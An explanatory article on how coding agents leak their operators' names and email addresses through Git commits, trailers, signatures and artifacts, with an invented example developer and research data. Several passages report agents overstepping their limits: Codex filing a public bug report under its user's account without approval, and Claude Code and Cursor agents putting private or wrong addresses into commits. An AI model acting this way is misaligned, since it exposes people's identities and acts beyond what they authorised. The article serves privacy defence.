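# Personal identity in the commits, binaries and notebooks that coding agents publish

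## How an agent comes to publish its operator's identity

Software developers have long published personal details along with their code, often without meaning to. Git, which most of them use to keep a project's history, records a name and an email address with every change it saves, and a compiler can copy file paths from a developer's disk into the program it produces. A language model with the right tools can now write, save, build and upload code in one session, on a person's computer and under that person's account, and can publish details that the person never typed.

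A coding agent is a language model with tools to edit files, run commands, and commit and push code. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, notes that most can commit their work automatically or have a tool for doing so, such as the command shell. The operator is the person the agent works for, usually on that person's account or machine.

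A local agent runs on the operator's own machine, while a cloud agent runs on a provider's machine and reaches the code through a linked account. GitHub offers both. Its command-line agent works in the user's current directory. Its cloud agent works in a temporary environment, where it creates the branch (a separate line of development), writes the commit messages and pushes the result, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. Visual Studio Code's *Explore Agentic Development* adds that the work continues after the user closes the editor. A local agent can therefore take identifying details from the operator's login name, folders and Git settings, while a cloud agent draws mainly on what the linked account supplies.

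A Git repository is a project's files together with their recorded history. Git's glossary defines a commit as a single point in that history. The commit object records the author, the committer and the date, and points to the files, which are stored separately. Pushing sends commits to another copy of the repository, usually on a code host. A push transfers everything in the branch's history that the other copy lacks, so one push can publish weeks of earlier commits, each with its own name and email address. If the receiving repository is public, the authorship data becomes public too, as GitHub warned in *Private emails, now more private* (2017).

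A build artifact is a file, such as a program, library, package or log, that a tool produces from source code. Developers often distribute artifacts as downloads outside the repository.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched 180 million repositories for traces of coding agents and attributed over 320,000 commits a month to them by the April 2026 snapshot. The true number is probably higher, since they also found that no single detection method captures more than a fraction of the activity. However, an agent's commit doesn't necessarily disclose anything its operator wanted to keep private, so these figures don't measure how often agents reveal such information.

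### Three routes

Personal data reaches the published files by automatic recording, by saved output, or by the model's own copying.

Tools can record an operator's identity without anyone deciding to include it. Git copies a name and email address from its settings into each commit, and a compiler may store a path that contains the login name. The developer kody-w describes an example in *The Attribution Problem*. Claude Code, running on kody-w's machine, wrote 338 lines of code for another person's project, copied the repository to kody-w's account, pushed a branch and opened a pull request, which is a request for a project's maintainers to accept a change. The maintainers accepted it in January 2026. The description included the line "Generated with Claude Code", but the author field named kody-w because the agent used that machine's Git settings.

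A person's identity can go on most of a project's commits even when an agent does all of the writing. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models translated a piece of advanced mathematics into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Language-model sessions generated all 2,778 commits, but Git recorded 2,314 of them (83.3%) under human author accounts, and 1,990 carried no mark of an agent. Early in the project, local sessions had committed under the accounts of the machines that hosted them. This is a single project with an unusual way of working, so it cannot give a rate for agents in general, and nothing suggests that these people minded seeing their names there.

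An agent running in the cloud doesn't use the settings on its operator's laptop, but the linked account's settings still apply. Some of the clearest complaints about mixed-up identities concern cloud agents.

Saved output is different because the data starts out somewhere harmless. Programs print details as they run, such as the folder they work in, the machine's name, or a few rows of the data they have just read. This text scrolls away on a screen, but it becomes a disclosure when a person or an agent saves it in a file or pastes it into a public page. Notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results, save such output by default.

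In *AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*, Nikola Balić describes leaving Codex to work overnight on a fault in some device firmware. The agent got stuck and filed a public bug report in another project's repository under his GitHub account. The report included serial logs, file paths and details of his environment. It caused no harm, and Balić calls it well structured, but he had never approved it. He had confined the agent to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protected the disk of his real one, but he had also given it a command-line tool with his GitHub credentials, which let it post under his name.

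Copying by the model is the least predictable route. A model's context is the text it works from, including instructions, files, the output of earlier commands and whatever the agent software adds, and the model can write any of it into a command or a file. Aident AI's *Claude Code Using Your Personal Email?* describes a bug report of 25 July 2026 in which a user found that Claude Code had placed the signed-in account's email address in the model's context. The user reported that the model then put the address into its commit commands for ten local commits. This overrode the no-reply address the user had already set up, which a code host issues so that a commit can credit an account without showing its real email address.

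That evidence is thin and doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. Aident AI sells a product for handling agents' credentials, its account rests on one user's report and some similar comments, and Anthropic had not confirmed the intent behind the behaviour when Aident AI wrote. The mechanism is still plausible, and a second report describes a related error in Cursor, a code editor with its own agents. According to *Cloud Agent co-author hook can be preempted by AI-hallucinated Co-authored-by trailer*, the agent sometimes imitates the co-author lines it finds in a project's history. These lines are trailers, structured lines at the end of a commit message that can hold a name and an email address. When the agent copies an old one, the new commit credits someone who had no part in the work and can publish their identity.

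Each route needs a different fix. The right setting keeps a private address out of Git's automatic record, but it did not help the user in the July report because the model's command overrode it.

### Why the operator may not notice

Someone who types the commit command by hand has at least a moment to think about what will leave the machine, but an operator whose agent runs the command may not get one. Kody-w learned of the pull request when someone else mentioned it, weeks after the maintainers had accepted it, and Balić found his bug report in the morning.

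Agents can ask for permission before they act, but the asking does not amount to much of a safeguard. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. The trouble for identity is that close reading would often not help. A prompt to approve an ordinary commit command shows the message and perhaps the file names. It does not show the name and address that Git is about to add. (The command in the July report was an exception, since there the address stood in the command itself.)

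Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started by default in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions and the operator sees fewer prompts. Anthropic says the classifier checks whether a push goes to a public, private or trusted destination and applies rules about secrets and confidential information. These checks could well stop private code from reaching a public repository. A push that the operator requested to a repository meant to be public is harder to judge, because the only thing wrong with the commit may be the email address in its author field. Anthropic does not describe a check for that address.

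The usual view of a code change hides the same fields. Reviewers mostly read the diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes but not author names, addresses or the contents of a compiled program. Kody-w doubts that many maintainers carefully read even the description above the diff. Anyone who looks for the data can still find it. Gérald Barré points out in *Hide your email address on GitHub* that anyone who clones a repository, copying it with its whole history, can list the authors' email addresses from the log.

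### Who stands to lose, and what counts as a leak

Exposure of an operator's identity most obviously matters to people who publish under a pseudonym. GitHub credits a commit to the account that lists the commit's email address, as its *Troubleshooting commits* explains, so a private address in the wrong commit can put another account's name on it. A single commit with the real address can also expose older work. *Large-Scale-Exploit of GitHub Repository Metadata and Preventive Measures* (2019) reports that one such commit was enough to link a user's no-reply commits to that address.

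Others use their real name everywhere but keep two parts of their life separate. In *Cloud Agent injects the wrong email in the Co-authored-by git hook*, a Cursor user, Hexcles, complained that a cloud agent signed work commits with a personal address instead of a work one. The forum reply confirmed that Cursor always used the primary address of the linked GitHub account, and the only workaround it offered was changing that address. In *Background Agents*, another user, running a Cursor version from October 2025, reported that pull requests made for a second GitHub account also named the first, which publicly connected the two. Neither person had hidden anything in the ordinary sense, and each address or account was fine in its own setting.

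Criminals can also use exposed addresses. GitHub (2020) reported that the Sawfish campaign used addresses in public commits to send developers phishing messages, fraudulent emails meant to capture passwords. SecurityWeek reported that Goissue, a phishing tool on sale by November 2024, extracts addresses from GitHub and comes with customizable email templates. A legal name or an employer's domain may do more harm than any phishing message to someone whom a stalker or a hostile group is already trying to find. *Developers Need Protection, Too* (2023) similarly warns that attackers can use profiles on code-hosting sites against specific people and groups.

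Most developers who sign their work do so on purpose, because they want the credit and because employers and collaborators look at it. *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* reports that, of the 2,926 open-source contributors who answered the question, 63% said they included their real name and 26% used a pseudonym that others could easily link to it. Another 9% used a pseudonym that was not linked to their real name anywhere, and 1.4% went further and used a different pseudonym on each platform. The survey predates coding agents, but if the proportions have held even roughly, about one contributor in ten uses a pseudonym that a stray address could link to their real name. Most of the others intend their name to appear in the author field.

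A name in a commit is therefore not proof of a leak. *Argus* (2025), which presents a system for finding leaked passwords and access keys in repositories, similarly does not count those that the developer clearly made public on purpose. A trace of identity is a leak if it reveals more than the operator chose to disclose in that place and to that audience. A work address in a work repository is not a leak, but the same person's private address is, unless they meant to use it there. Accepting a default years ago, or entering an address only for private projects, hardly counts as choosing to publish that address.

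The test is hard to apply from a file alone, because the file usually doesn't record the operator's choice. A researcher who counts names or paths in public repositories therefore can't tell what share of them are leaks. A program that inspects commits before publication has the same problem unless the operator has told it which identity to use.

### The example of Mara Lind

Mara Lind, a developer invented to illustrate the test, has the login name mlind on a laptop called mlind-mbp, and her private email address is mara.lind@example.com. She publishes software as "graywren" and has never connected that name with her own. She asks a local agent to commit the code for a small tool, build a downloadable program, add a notebook that demonstrates it, and push everything to graywren's public repository.

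She has chosen to disclose the code and the name graywren. Anything in the release that leads to Mara Lind is a leak, including a bare "mlind", which gives away less than the full address but more than she agreed to. It could surface in:

- the author and committer fields of the commits
- a trailer, or the text of a commit message or pull request
- file paths inside the compiled program
- the debug symbols, data that links the program's machine code back to its source files
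- a build or test log that the agent saves with the project
- a settings file, or the author entry of a package
- the saved outputs of the notebook, including any of her own data that it displays

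## How Git fills in the author's name and email

Git stores each commit as a short piece of text. The command `git cat-file -p HEAD` prints the latest one. If Mara Lind's agent committed under her real name and private address, the output might look like this (the two long identifiers come from an example in Git's own book):

```
tree 0155eb4229851634a0f03eb265b69f5a2d56f341
parent fdf4fc3344e67ab068f836878b6c4951e3b15f3d
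author Mara Lind <mara.lind@example.com> 1791236400 +0200
committer Mara Lind <mara.lind@example.com> 1791236400 +0200

Add command-line options
```

The tree line identifies a snapshot of the project's files and folders. Each parent line identifies a preceding commit, so a project's first commit has none and a merge of two branches has two. The author and committer lines come next, followed by a blank line and the message, which includes any trailers.

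The number after each address is a time, in seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC, and +0200 is the computer's time-zone offset. Here the time is 21:40 UTC on 5 October 2026, or 23:40 on Mara's laptop. Git adds the offset whatever name the commit uses, so a commit by "graywren" still reveals her time zone.

### Author and committer

The author is the person who wrote the change, and the committer is the person who created the commit object. They are usually the same person but can differ when someone reworks an existing commit.

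According to Git's manual for the commit command, `--amend` replaces the latest commit but keeps its author. If Mara spots her private address in that commit, corrects her settings and tells the agent to amend it, the new commit will have the right address in the committer line but still have the private one in the author line. She needs `--amend --reset-author`, which makes the committer the author and renews the author's time stamp.

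The `--author` option replaces the author but not the committer, so an agent that uses it to supply a no-reply address can still publish a private address in the committer field. The default output of `git log` shows only the author, so the committer address is easy to miss.

If the value of `--author` is not in the standard form `Name <address>`, Git treats it as a search pattern and copies the author's name and address from the first matching commit it finds. An agent that runs `git commit --author=graywren` could therefore reuse a private address from one of graywren's earlier commits.

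### Where Git looks for an identity

Git settles the name and the email separately. For the author of a new commit, it takes the first value it finds in this order:

1. the `--author` option
2. the environment variables `GIT_AUTHOR_NAME` and `GIT_AUTHOR_EMAIL`
3. the configuration entries `author.name` and `author.email`
4. the configuration entries `user.name` and `user.email`
5. for the email only, the environment variable `EMAIL`
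6. a guess from the login account and the computer's name

The commit command has no option for setting the committer fields, so they follow the same order from step 2 on, with `GIT_COMMITTER_EMAIL`, `committer.email` and so on.

Environment variables are named values that a program inherits from whatever started it, so agent software can set them for every command the agent runs. Configuration comes mostly from files, which Git reads in order: the system-wide file, the user's own ("global") settings, the repository's file, and sometimes one for a single working copy. According to Git's configuration manual, Git uses the last value it reads. A setting for one command, such as `git -c user.email=...`, overrides all of the files.

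In Git 2.51, *ident.c*, the source file that builds the author and committer lines, reads `EMAIL` only if the configuration supplies no email address. The manual for the commit command correctly places `EMAIL` after `user.email`, but Git's description of the `user` settings wrongly lists it among the variables that override configuration.

The author and committer environment variables override a setting passed for one command with `-c`. If `GIT_AUTHOR_EMAIL` holds Mara's private address, a commit made with `git -c user.email=...` still records that address, because `-c` changes only the configuration, which Git uses only when the variable is unset. To override the variable for one commit, the agent has to give it a new value or use `--author`, and set the committer's email separately.

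An `author.email` entry also takes precedence over `user.email`, regardless of where each is set. An `author.email` in Mara's global file would override a `user.email` in the repository's settings, or even one that the agent passes with `-c`, although repository settings normally override global ones. Most people set only the `user` entries, so this is probably rare.

The name and email are separate, so they can come from different places. If agent software sets only `GIT_AUTHOR_NAME` to "graywren" on a laptop with Mara's private address in the global file, the commit's author would be `graywren <mara.lind@example.com>`. This is arguably worse for Mara than a commit entirely under her real name, because it explicitly links her to "graywren".

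GitHub's *Setting your commit email address* recommends running `git config` to confirm the address after changing it. That command shows the configured `user.email`, and the `--show-origin` option adds the file it came from, but neither shows whether an environment variable or an `author.email` entry overrides it. `git var GIT_AUTHOR_IDENT` is a better test because it prints the author line Git would use, and `git var GIT_COMMITTER_IDENT` does the same for the committer. The agent should run both in its own session, since the operator's terminal may have different environment variables.

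### Mara Lind's commit under three settings

Suppose that no environment variables interfere, and that Mara's agent runs a plain `git commit`.

**No configuration.** Git takes the name from the full-name entry of her account on the laptop. For the email it joins her login name to a host name, which on some Linux systems comes from the file `/etc/mailname` and otherwise from the computer itself. If the laptop's host name is mlind-mbp.local, the author line is:

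```
author Mara Lind <mlind@mlind-mbp.local> 1791236400 +0200
```

The address is useless for sending mail, but the line contains her full name, her login name and the name of her laptop.

If the host name is mlind-mbp, without a dot, and Git can't find a longer form on the network, the commit fails. Git reports that it is "unable to auto-detect email address" and suggests commands for setting a global name and email. This error is safer than a commit that discloses automatically detected details, but an agent that follows the suggestion has to supply a name and address, and the global file would then apply them to the operator's other projects too.

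When `user.useConfigOnly` is true (the default is false), Git stops with an error instead of guessing the name or email, and it ignores `EMAIL`. Git's documentation suggests combining this setting with a global name but no global email, so that each newly cloned repository needs an address before the first commit. Someone with a pseudonym would do better to leave the name out of the global file too. The setting doesn't block `GIT_AUTHOR_EMAIL` or catch a wrong address already in the configuration.

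**A global private address.** Mara set her real name and private address for all repositories years ago, when she had no pseudonym to protect. The result is the line from the start of this section:

```
author Mara Lind <mara.lind@example.com> 1791236400 +0200
```

Git has followed her settings exactly, and nothing warns her or the agent that they are wrong for this project.

**A no-reply address for the repository.** Mara now runs `git config user.email` inside the repository, with graywren's no-reply address from GitHub. She leaves her global settings alone:

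```
author Mara Lind <12345678+graywren@users.noreply.github.com> 1791236400 +0200
```

The private address is gone, but the name still comes from the global file, and her real name now stands beside her pseudonym. She also has to set `user.name` in the repository:

```
author graywren <12345678+graywren@users.noreply.github.com> 1791236400 +0200
```

This line matches what she agreed to disclose. But the setting applies only to this copy of the repository, because cloning doesn't copy the repository's configuration file. If the agent clones the repository into another folder, its commits there will use the global settings again.

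### What the hash protects, and who can read the fields

Git identifies each commit by a hash, which is a checksum of its content. In the calculation that Git's book describes, Git applies the SHA-1 function to the object's type and size, followed by its content. That content includes the author and committer lines, so changing one letter of an address gives the commit a different hash. Each later commit on the branch has a parent line containing the hash of the commit before it, so correcting an address means replacing that commit and every one after it.

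The hash doesn't show that the author line is true. Git accepts almost any name and address, and according to its manual, the name has no effect on authentication. A code host checks the credentials of whoever pushes, but the author line may name somebody else. Mara's agent can push with graywren's credentials and still publish commits that list Mara Lind as the author.

A clone of a public repository includes both lines, but on GitHub a reader can see the author's email address without cloning. Adding `.patch` to the end of a public commit's URL shows the commit as plain text formatted as an email, with the author's name and email address in the "From" line. The ordinary commit page shows the account that GitHub has matched to the email address. If Mara had added her private email address to graywren's account, she could look at that page, see only "graywren", and wrongly conclude that her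 private address wasn't visible.

### How GitHub matches an address to an account

GitHub matches commits to accounts by email address, so an operator who wants credit for a commit has to add the commit's email address to their account in GitHub's settings. GitHub notes that changing the address in Git later affects only new commits.

According to GitHub's *Email addresses reference*, accounts created after 18 July 2017 have a no-reply address made up of an ID number, a plus sign and the username, followed by `@users.noreply.github.com`. Accounts that had turned on email privacy by then have only the username before the `@`, unless they switch to the newer form. GitHub matches these addresses to the account automatically. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Public email configuration* tells staff to use them to keep their work addresses out of commits.

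Turning on email privacy in GitHub's settings makes GitHub use the no-reply address for commits made on its website, but it doesn't change Git's configuration on the operator's computer. When GitHub introduced an optional block on pushes that expose a private address (see the section on checks before publication), it told users to set the no-reply address in Git as well.

The ID number keeps commits connected to an account after its owner changes the username, but commits with the older form lose that connection. Keeping the connection can also expose the old identity of someone who renamed their account to leave it behind. If graywren's account had once been "maralind", the old commits would still contain that username, and the shared ID number would link them to the new ones.

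No-reply addresses are not secret either. Anyone can look up a user's ID number through GitHub's public interface and construct the address, according to a comment on the signing tool discussed below. Since Git doesn't verify authors, a stranger could put graywren's no-reply address on a commit she had nothing to do with. The address hides Mara's mailbox but publicly identifies graywren's account, so it protects her only while nothing else connects that account to her.

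### Signatures can carry a second address

A developer can sign a commit to let others check that the holder of a particular key approved it. With the traditional OpenPGP system, the public key usually includes its owner's name and email address, and developers publish it so that others can verify their signatures. By default, Git looks for a key that matches the committer's identity, but the operator can name a different one. If Mara chose a key she once made for her private email, graywren's signatures would point to a public key containing her real name, even though neither identity line showed it.

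Gitsign, a tool from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, lets developers sign commits without managing a long-term key. The developer logs in with an account such as GitHub or Google. Sigstore's certificate service, Fulcio, then issues a short-lived certificate containing the email address that the login provider supplies, and gitsign stores the certificate in the commit's signature.

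In June 2022, GitHub user leighmcculloch reported in *Exposes private email address from GitHub* that gitsign 0.1.0 had put a private email address into a signed commit. It did this even for users who had told GitHub to keep their address private and to reject commits containing it. A plain text search of the commit would not normally find an address in the signature, because the signature is encoded.

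The address can also end up outside the commit. According to Sigstore's notes on gitsign, the tool by default also records the certificate, which may include the user's email, in a public log called Rekor. Gitsign makes this record when it signs, so the address can become public before anyone pushes the commit, even if the repository stays private. In a post on privacy from about the same time as the report, Sigstore confirmed that its default process exposed GitHub addresses that were not otherwise public. The post's author searched the log for their own email address and found 112 entries.

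It is unclear whether Sigstore has resolved the problem. The maintainers agreed with the complaint and traced the address to the login token from Dex, the software that handles Sigstore's logins. Sigstore's *Proposal* later raised the option of using GitHub usernames in certificates, and one contributor suggested no-reply addresses instead. Others worried that existing software might expect a single identity per certificate, and that offering two kinds of GitHub login would confuse people. The original report was still on Sigstore's list of gitsign issues in 2023.

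Dex's *Authentication Through GitHub* now describes a setting that returns the user's no-reply address, so a software fix exists. It is unclear whether Sigstore's public service uses this setting, so an operator who signs through GitHub should assume for now that their primary address will become public.

Mara could avoid the problem by signing with an ordinary key that she creates only for graywren. Sigstore also mentions logging in with a Google account under a pseudonym, but warns that this may violate the login provider's terms. If she stays with gitsign, she can set `gitsign.matchCommitter` to true. According to Sigstore, gitsign then compares the certificate's address with the committer's `user.email`. A private address in the certificate would not match the no-reply address in her settings, so the check should fail. But Fulcio would already have issued the certificate and entered it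 in its own public log.

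## What coding agents write in their commits

A plain `git commit` records the identity in Git's settings, but the vendor of a coding agent can change what the commit records. The vendor can set the author before the agent starts work, add trailers to the commit message, or have the agent commit under its own account. Vendors have chosen different designs, which disclose different things about the operator.

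### Whose name goes where

When Claude Code runs on the operator's machine, Git fills in the commit's author field. By default, according to *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (Tietze, 2025), the commit carries the operator's name, and Claude Code adds a co-author trailer and a line with an emoji crediting Claude. The trailer's address, `noreply@anthropic.com`, is the same for every user, so it identifies the tool but not the user. A public commit reveals whatever name and address the operator's Git settings contain, and that the operator used Claude Code.

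Cursor's local agent adds a similar trailer. In the forum thread *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*, a user demanded a way to remove it, and a reply pointed to a switch in Cursor's settings. Such marks are generally optional. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Claude Code users can replace its attribution with any text, and that Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. Turning the mark off removes the agent's name but leaves the operator's.

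When an operator runs Claude Code on the web or through Remote Control, it can also include a session link in commits and pull requests. Anthropic has added a setting, `attribution.sessionUrl`, that leaves the link out. Two commits with the same link presumably came from the same session, so a shared link could connect two identities that one person publishes under.

GitHub's cloud agent, Copilot, is the author of every commit it makes, and the person who gave it the task is the co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. Each commit also has an `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer, a permanent link to the session logs, which GitHub offers for use in code review and audits. Those logs can include the operator's instructions, so it matters who can open them.

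A commit that names its operator in a trailer instead of the author field still identifies them publicly, because the trailer is part of the commit message, which people are more likely to read than the raw author line. Even a no-reply address in the trailer names the operator's account. Deleting the trailer would not separate the operator from the work, because GitHub also links the two outside the commit. GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* explains that a search for one user's pull requests now also returns those that Copilot opened for that user, and that a new overview page gives the author as "username with Copilot".

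Cursor's cloud agents follow the same pattern. They always commit as "Cursor Agent" and add the user as co-author, according to a reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, in the forum thread *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*. The opt-out setting covers only the local agent, which the reply calls a known gap. The reply suggests deleting the lines that contain Cursor's address, or changing the author when merging. Those workarounds remove Cursor's name, as the user who complained wanted, but an operator with a pseudonym may well need to keep Cursor's name and remove their own.

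Some agents commit under a vendor's account without this fixed arrangement for naming the operator. Claude Code can do so too, and Tietze argues that operators who hand over the whole commit should let Claude be its author. This keeps the operator out of the author field but not necessarily out of the commit. If Mara's agent used `--author` for the purpose, her global settings would still fill in the committer:

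```
author Claude <noreply@anthropic.com> 1791236400 +0200
committer Mara Lind <mara.lind@example.com> 1791236400 +0200
```

Aider, an open-source command-line agent, puts "(aider)" after the operator's name in the author field. The suffix shows that the agent contributed, but the commit still reveals as much about the operator as an ordinary one does. The suffix also makes Aider's users easy to list. Khosravani and Mockus searched for it in the author names in their December 2024 data and found 355 developers and an exact commit count for each.

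Amp, another coding agent, lets operators choose a name and email address for commits that differ from those on their Amp account, according to its *No Mailmap Required* (August 2026). When Amp starts an "orb", the environment in which the agent works, it sets Git's author and committer environment variables to the chosen identity. These override Git's configuration files, so an old address in a file should not appear in new commits.

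This is the best of the designs for someone like Mara, but it has two drawbacks. Amp requires a verified address and verifies it by emailing a link. GitHub's no-reply addresses can't receive mail, so she would need a separate mailbox for graywren unless Amp exempts those addresses. In a shared workspace, the administrator decides whether commits carry Amp's own identity, each member's Amp account, or an identity that each member chooses. If the administrator picks the Amp accounts, members' login addresses may appear in public commits.

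The table below applies these designs to Mara. It assumes that her global Git settings still contain her real name and private address, that she has linked graywren's GitHub account to the cloud agents, and that the account's primary address is the same private one.

| Agent | Author field | What the commit reveals about Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default | Mara Lind | Real name, private address, use of Claude Code |
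| Claude Code, with Claude set by `--author` | Claude | Real name and private address, as committer |
| Aider | Mara Lind (aider) | Real name, private address, use of Aider |
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot | The account name graywren, as co-author |
| Cursor cloud agent | Cursor Agent | Her private address, as co-author |
| Amp, with an identity she chose | graywren | The address she verified for graywren |

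Setting graywren's name and no-reply address in the repository would fix the results for Claude Code and Aider, but not for Cursor's cloud agent, which doesn't read the settings on her laptop.

### How often the agent is the author

Vendors' descriptions don't show which names end up in public commits. The best evidence comes from the census by Khosravani and Mockus, who searched World of Code, a research collection of public Git repositories. They sort agents by the traces they leave:

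- **Type A:** the agent commits under an account of its own.
- **Type B:** the agent leaves a fixed phrase or trailer in the commit message, such as "Generated by Replit".
- **Type C:** the agent's name follows a human author's name, as with Aider.
- **Type D:** the agent leaves a mark in fewer than 0.5% of commits, so the main evidence is a configuration file in the project, such as `copilot-instructions.md`.

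One agent can leave several of these traces. Two searches together found 850,157 Claude Code commits in the October 2025 snapshot. Searching the author field for Anthropic's no-reply address found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%, and searching the commit messages found another 821,824. (These two counts add up to 179 fewer than the published total, too small a gap to change the percentage.) In the April 2026 snapshot, the author search found 4.0% of the Claude Code commits.

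Roughly 29 out of 30 Claude Code commits that the researchers could find listed someone other than Claude as the author, probably because Git by default fills in the author from the operator's own settings. People don't seem to have written most of this code themselves and merely credited Claude for some help. When the researchers examined 146 correctly identified Type B commits from several agents, they judged only seven to be human work with an agent as co-author. This suggests that hundreds of thousands of public commits name a person as the author of changes that an agent made.

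Some of these commits may not expose a real name, because the author might be a pseudonym with a no-reply address, a shared account, or another automated account. The census doesn't separate these cases. The searches also ignored the committer field, so some of the 28,154 commits with Claude as author may still name the operator there.

The percentage is also uncertain, though probably not by enough to change the conclusion. In a hand check of 80 Type B matches from the October 2025 snapshot, 75% were correct. If that rate held for Claude Code's messages, the share with Claude as author would rise from 3.3% to about 4.4%. Including commits without any mark would lower the share, since most of them presumably carry the operator's name, but nobody knows how many there are. In April 2026, 21,078 projects contained a Claude configuration file, and 36.4% of these had no commit with a Claude mark.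 Either these projects weren't using Claude Code to commit at the time, or its work was committed under people's names alone.

The result shouldn't be extended to cloud agents. The October 2025 snapshot holds 1,127,201 commits by Copilot's cloud agent under its own account, more than all the Claude Code commits that the researchers found. They counted Copilot's commits only through that account, so they can't tell what share of its work appears under other names. Still, the figures fit the vendors' designs, in which local agents usually commit under the user's identity and cloud agents usually commit under their own.

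A cloud agent's name can also disappear when its pull request is merged. A separate dataset contains 814,522 pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. They attribute the difference to squash merging, in which a maintainer combines a pull request's commits into one and loses the agent's mark. The combined commit probably carries the name of a person or their account instead.

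*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* provides a check on searches for agent accounts and trailers, because agents are known to have made all 2,778 of the project's commits. Only 464 (16.7%) were under accounts named for agents, and another 324 were under human accounts with an agent as co-author. Such a search would therefore have found at most 788 commits, or 28%.

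The early local sessions partly explain this, because they used their hosts' Git credentials. But authorship also depends heavily on the setup. Of the project's 788 marked commits, 59% had an agent's account as author, far above the census figure for Claude Code.

### Reports of the wrong identity

In the cases so far, the agents did what their vendors designed them to do. Users have also reported agents that published, or were about to publish, an identity the user had tried to keep out. These individual reports can't show how common the problem is.

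In the July 2026 report, Claude Code version 2.1.220 put a user's account email address into their commits. According to Aident AI, Claude Code had added a block called `userEmail` to the model's context, with a sentence stating the address, and the model passed that address to Git with `git -c user.email=...`. Several people in a Reddit discussion described similar behaviour, including the address appearing in a package's author entry and in outgoing web requests.

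Aident AI advises against relying on an instruction such as "never use my email" in `CLAUDE.md`, the project file that gives Claude Code its instructions, because this leaves the address in the context and works only if the model complies. An automatic check of the finished author line doesn't depend on the model's compliance (see the section on checks before publication).

An operator who notices the next day that an agent's commit has a wrong address may have to amend the commit by hand. In auto mode, Claude Code blocks `git commit --amend` if the agent didn't make the commit in the current session, according to Anthropic's release notes. The rule protects other people's commits from careless changes.

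When Aident AI wrote about the report, the issue was still open and Anthropic had not published a supported way to remove the address from the context. Anthropic has since made a change to Claude Code that may be related. According to the changelog (Anthropic, 2026), on 3 November 2026 it added a check that asks the user before a web or shell command sends the account's email address to the network. On 9 November it narrowed the check, which now refuses only shell commands that contain the address and name a User-Agent, the label a program uses to identify itself to a website.

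Neither changelog entry mentions commits. The narrower check would probably not have helped in July, because a commit command has no reason to name a User-Agent and only writes to the local disk. The later `git push` uses the network, but by then the address is inside the commits and doesn't appear in the command. Anthropic may have fixed the problem another way, since some changelog entries consist only of "Bug fixes and reliability improvements". Until Anthropic confirms a fix, operators should check the author line of their commits.

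Both reports about Cursor concern how its cloud agents choose the co-author. Hexcles had signed up for Cursor with a work address, but the cloud agent's work commits carried a personal address instead. The person who replied on the forum agreed that this was "not ideal".

The user in *Background Agents* whose two GitHub accounts became linked had set Git, Cursor's settings and the GitHub authorisation to the second account. The agent still named the first account, which the user had used to log in to Cursor. For someone with a pseudonym, such a link is worse than a stray email address. The thread closed automatically, and no one reported a fix in it.

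If both accounts are accurate, Cursor's cloud agent took the operator's identity from the linked login regardless of the repository, and no Git setting on the operator's computer could have prevented that. Cursor may have changed this since, especially as the second report concerns a version from October 2025. The cautious course for now is to keep a separate Cursor login for each identity, linked only to that identity's GitHub account, and to inspect the first pull request in a private repository.

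### Recording responsibility without exposing the operator

Most people who study agents' commits want more attribution. Khosravani and Mockus warn that if agent-written commits look like human ones, people who use the software cannot reliably judge where its code came from. They call for a standard mark in Git commits, like the Signed-off-by trailer that contributors to some projects use to certify their right to submit the code. Tietze argues for attribution on grounds of honesty, and adds that a clear record of what the agent committed could help companies with the EU's AI Act, though he earns money advising engineering teams on such practices.

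Their case would be weaker if anyone could recognise an agent's work by reading it. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established public repositories. They identified agent commits by their signatures, such as bot accounts and co-author trailers, then removed the signatures and trained detectors to tell agent commits from human ones. They tested the detectors on repositories not used in training.

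The detectors ranked commits fairly well. Given one random agent commit and one random human commit, the best detector would rank the agent's higher about 86% of the time. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits in the test, and picking out individual agent commits was much harder. The highest precision any detector reached on the full test set was 0.332, so about two in three of the commits it flagged had human labels. In a batch of 1,000 commits, 59 of them by agents, this detector would flag about 29 of the agent commits and miss the other 30. It would also flag about 59 human commits.

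The detectors mostly picked up the length of the commit message. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for the median human message. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same repository and month, their best score for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600, where 0.5 is no better than chance. An operator could presumably remove this clue with one line of instructions asking for shorter messages.

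The true precision could be higher than 0.332, because some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. Horikawa and colleagues labelled a commit "human" if it had no recognised sign of an agent, and the 1,990 unmarked commits in the MIP* = RE project would have met that description. They say they don't know which way such labelling errors bias their results. Even so, a detector like this isn't reliable enough to justify accusing a contributor.

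The researchers conclude that projects that need to know about agents should require disclosure, and that vendors should record it when the agent makes the commit. They would like attribution that survives edits and squash merges, such as signed metadata, instead of a trailer that anyone can delete. This would make the record more reliable but mistakes harder to correct. If Cursor had put the wrong address for Hexcles into permanent signed metadata, deleting a line at merge time would not have been enough to remove it. Gitsign signatures can already carry an address that its owner meant to keep private.

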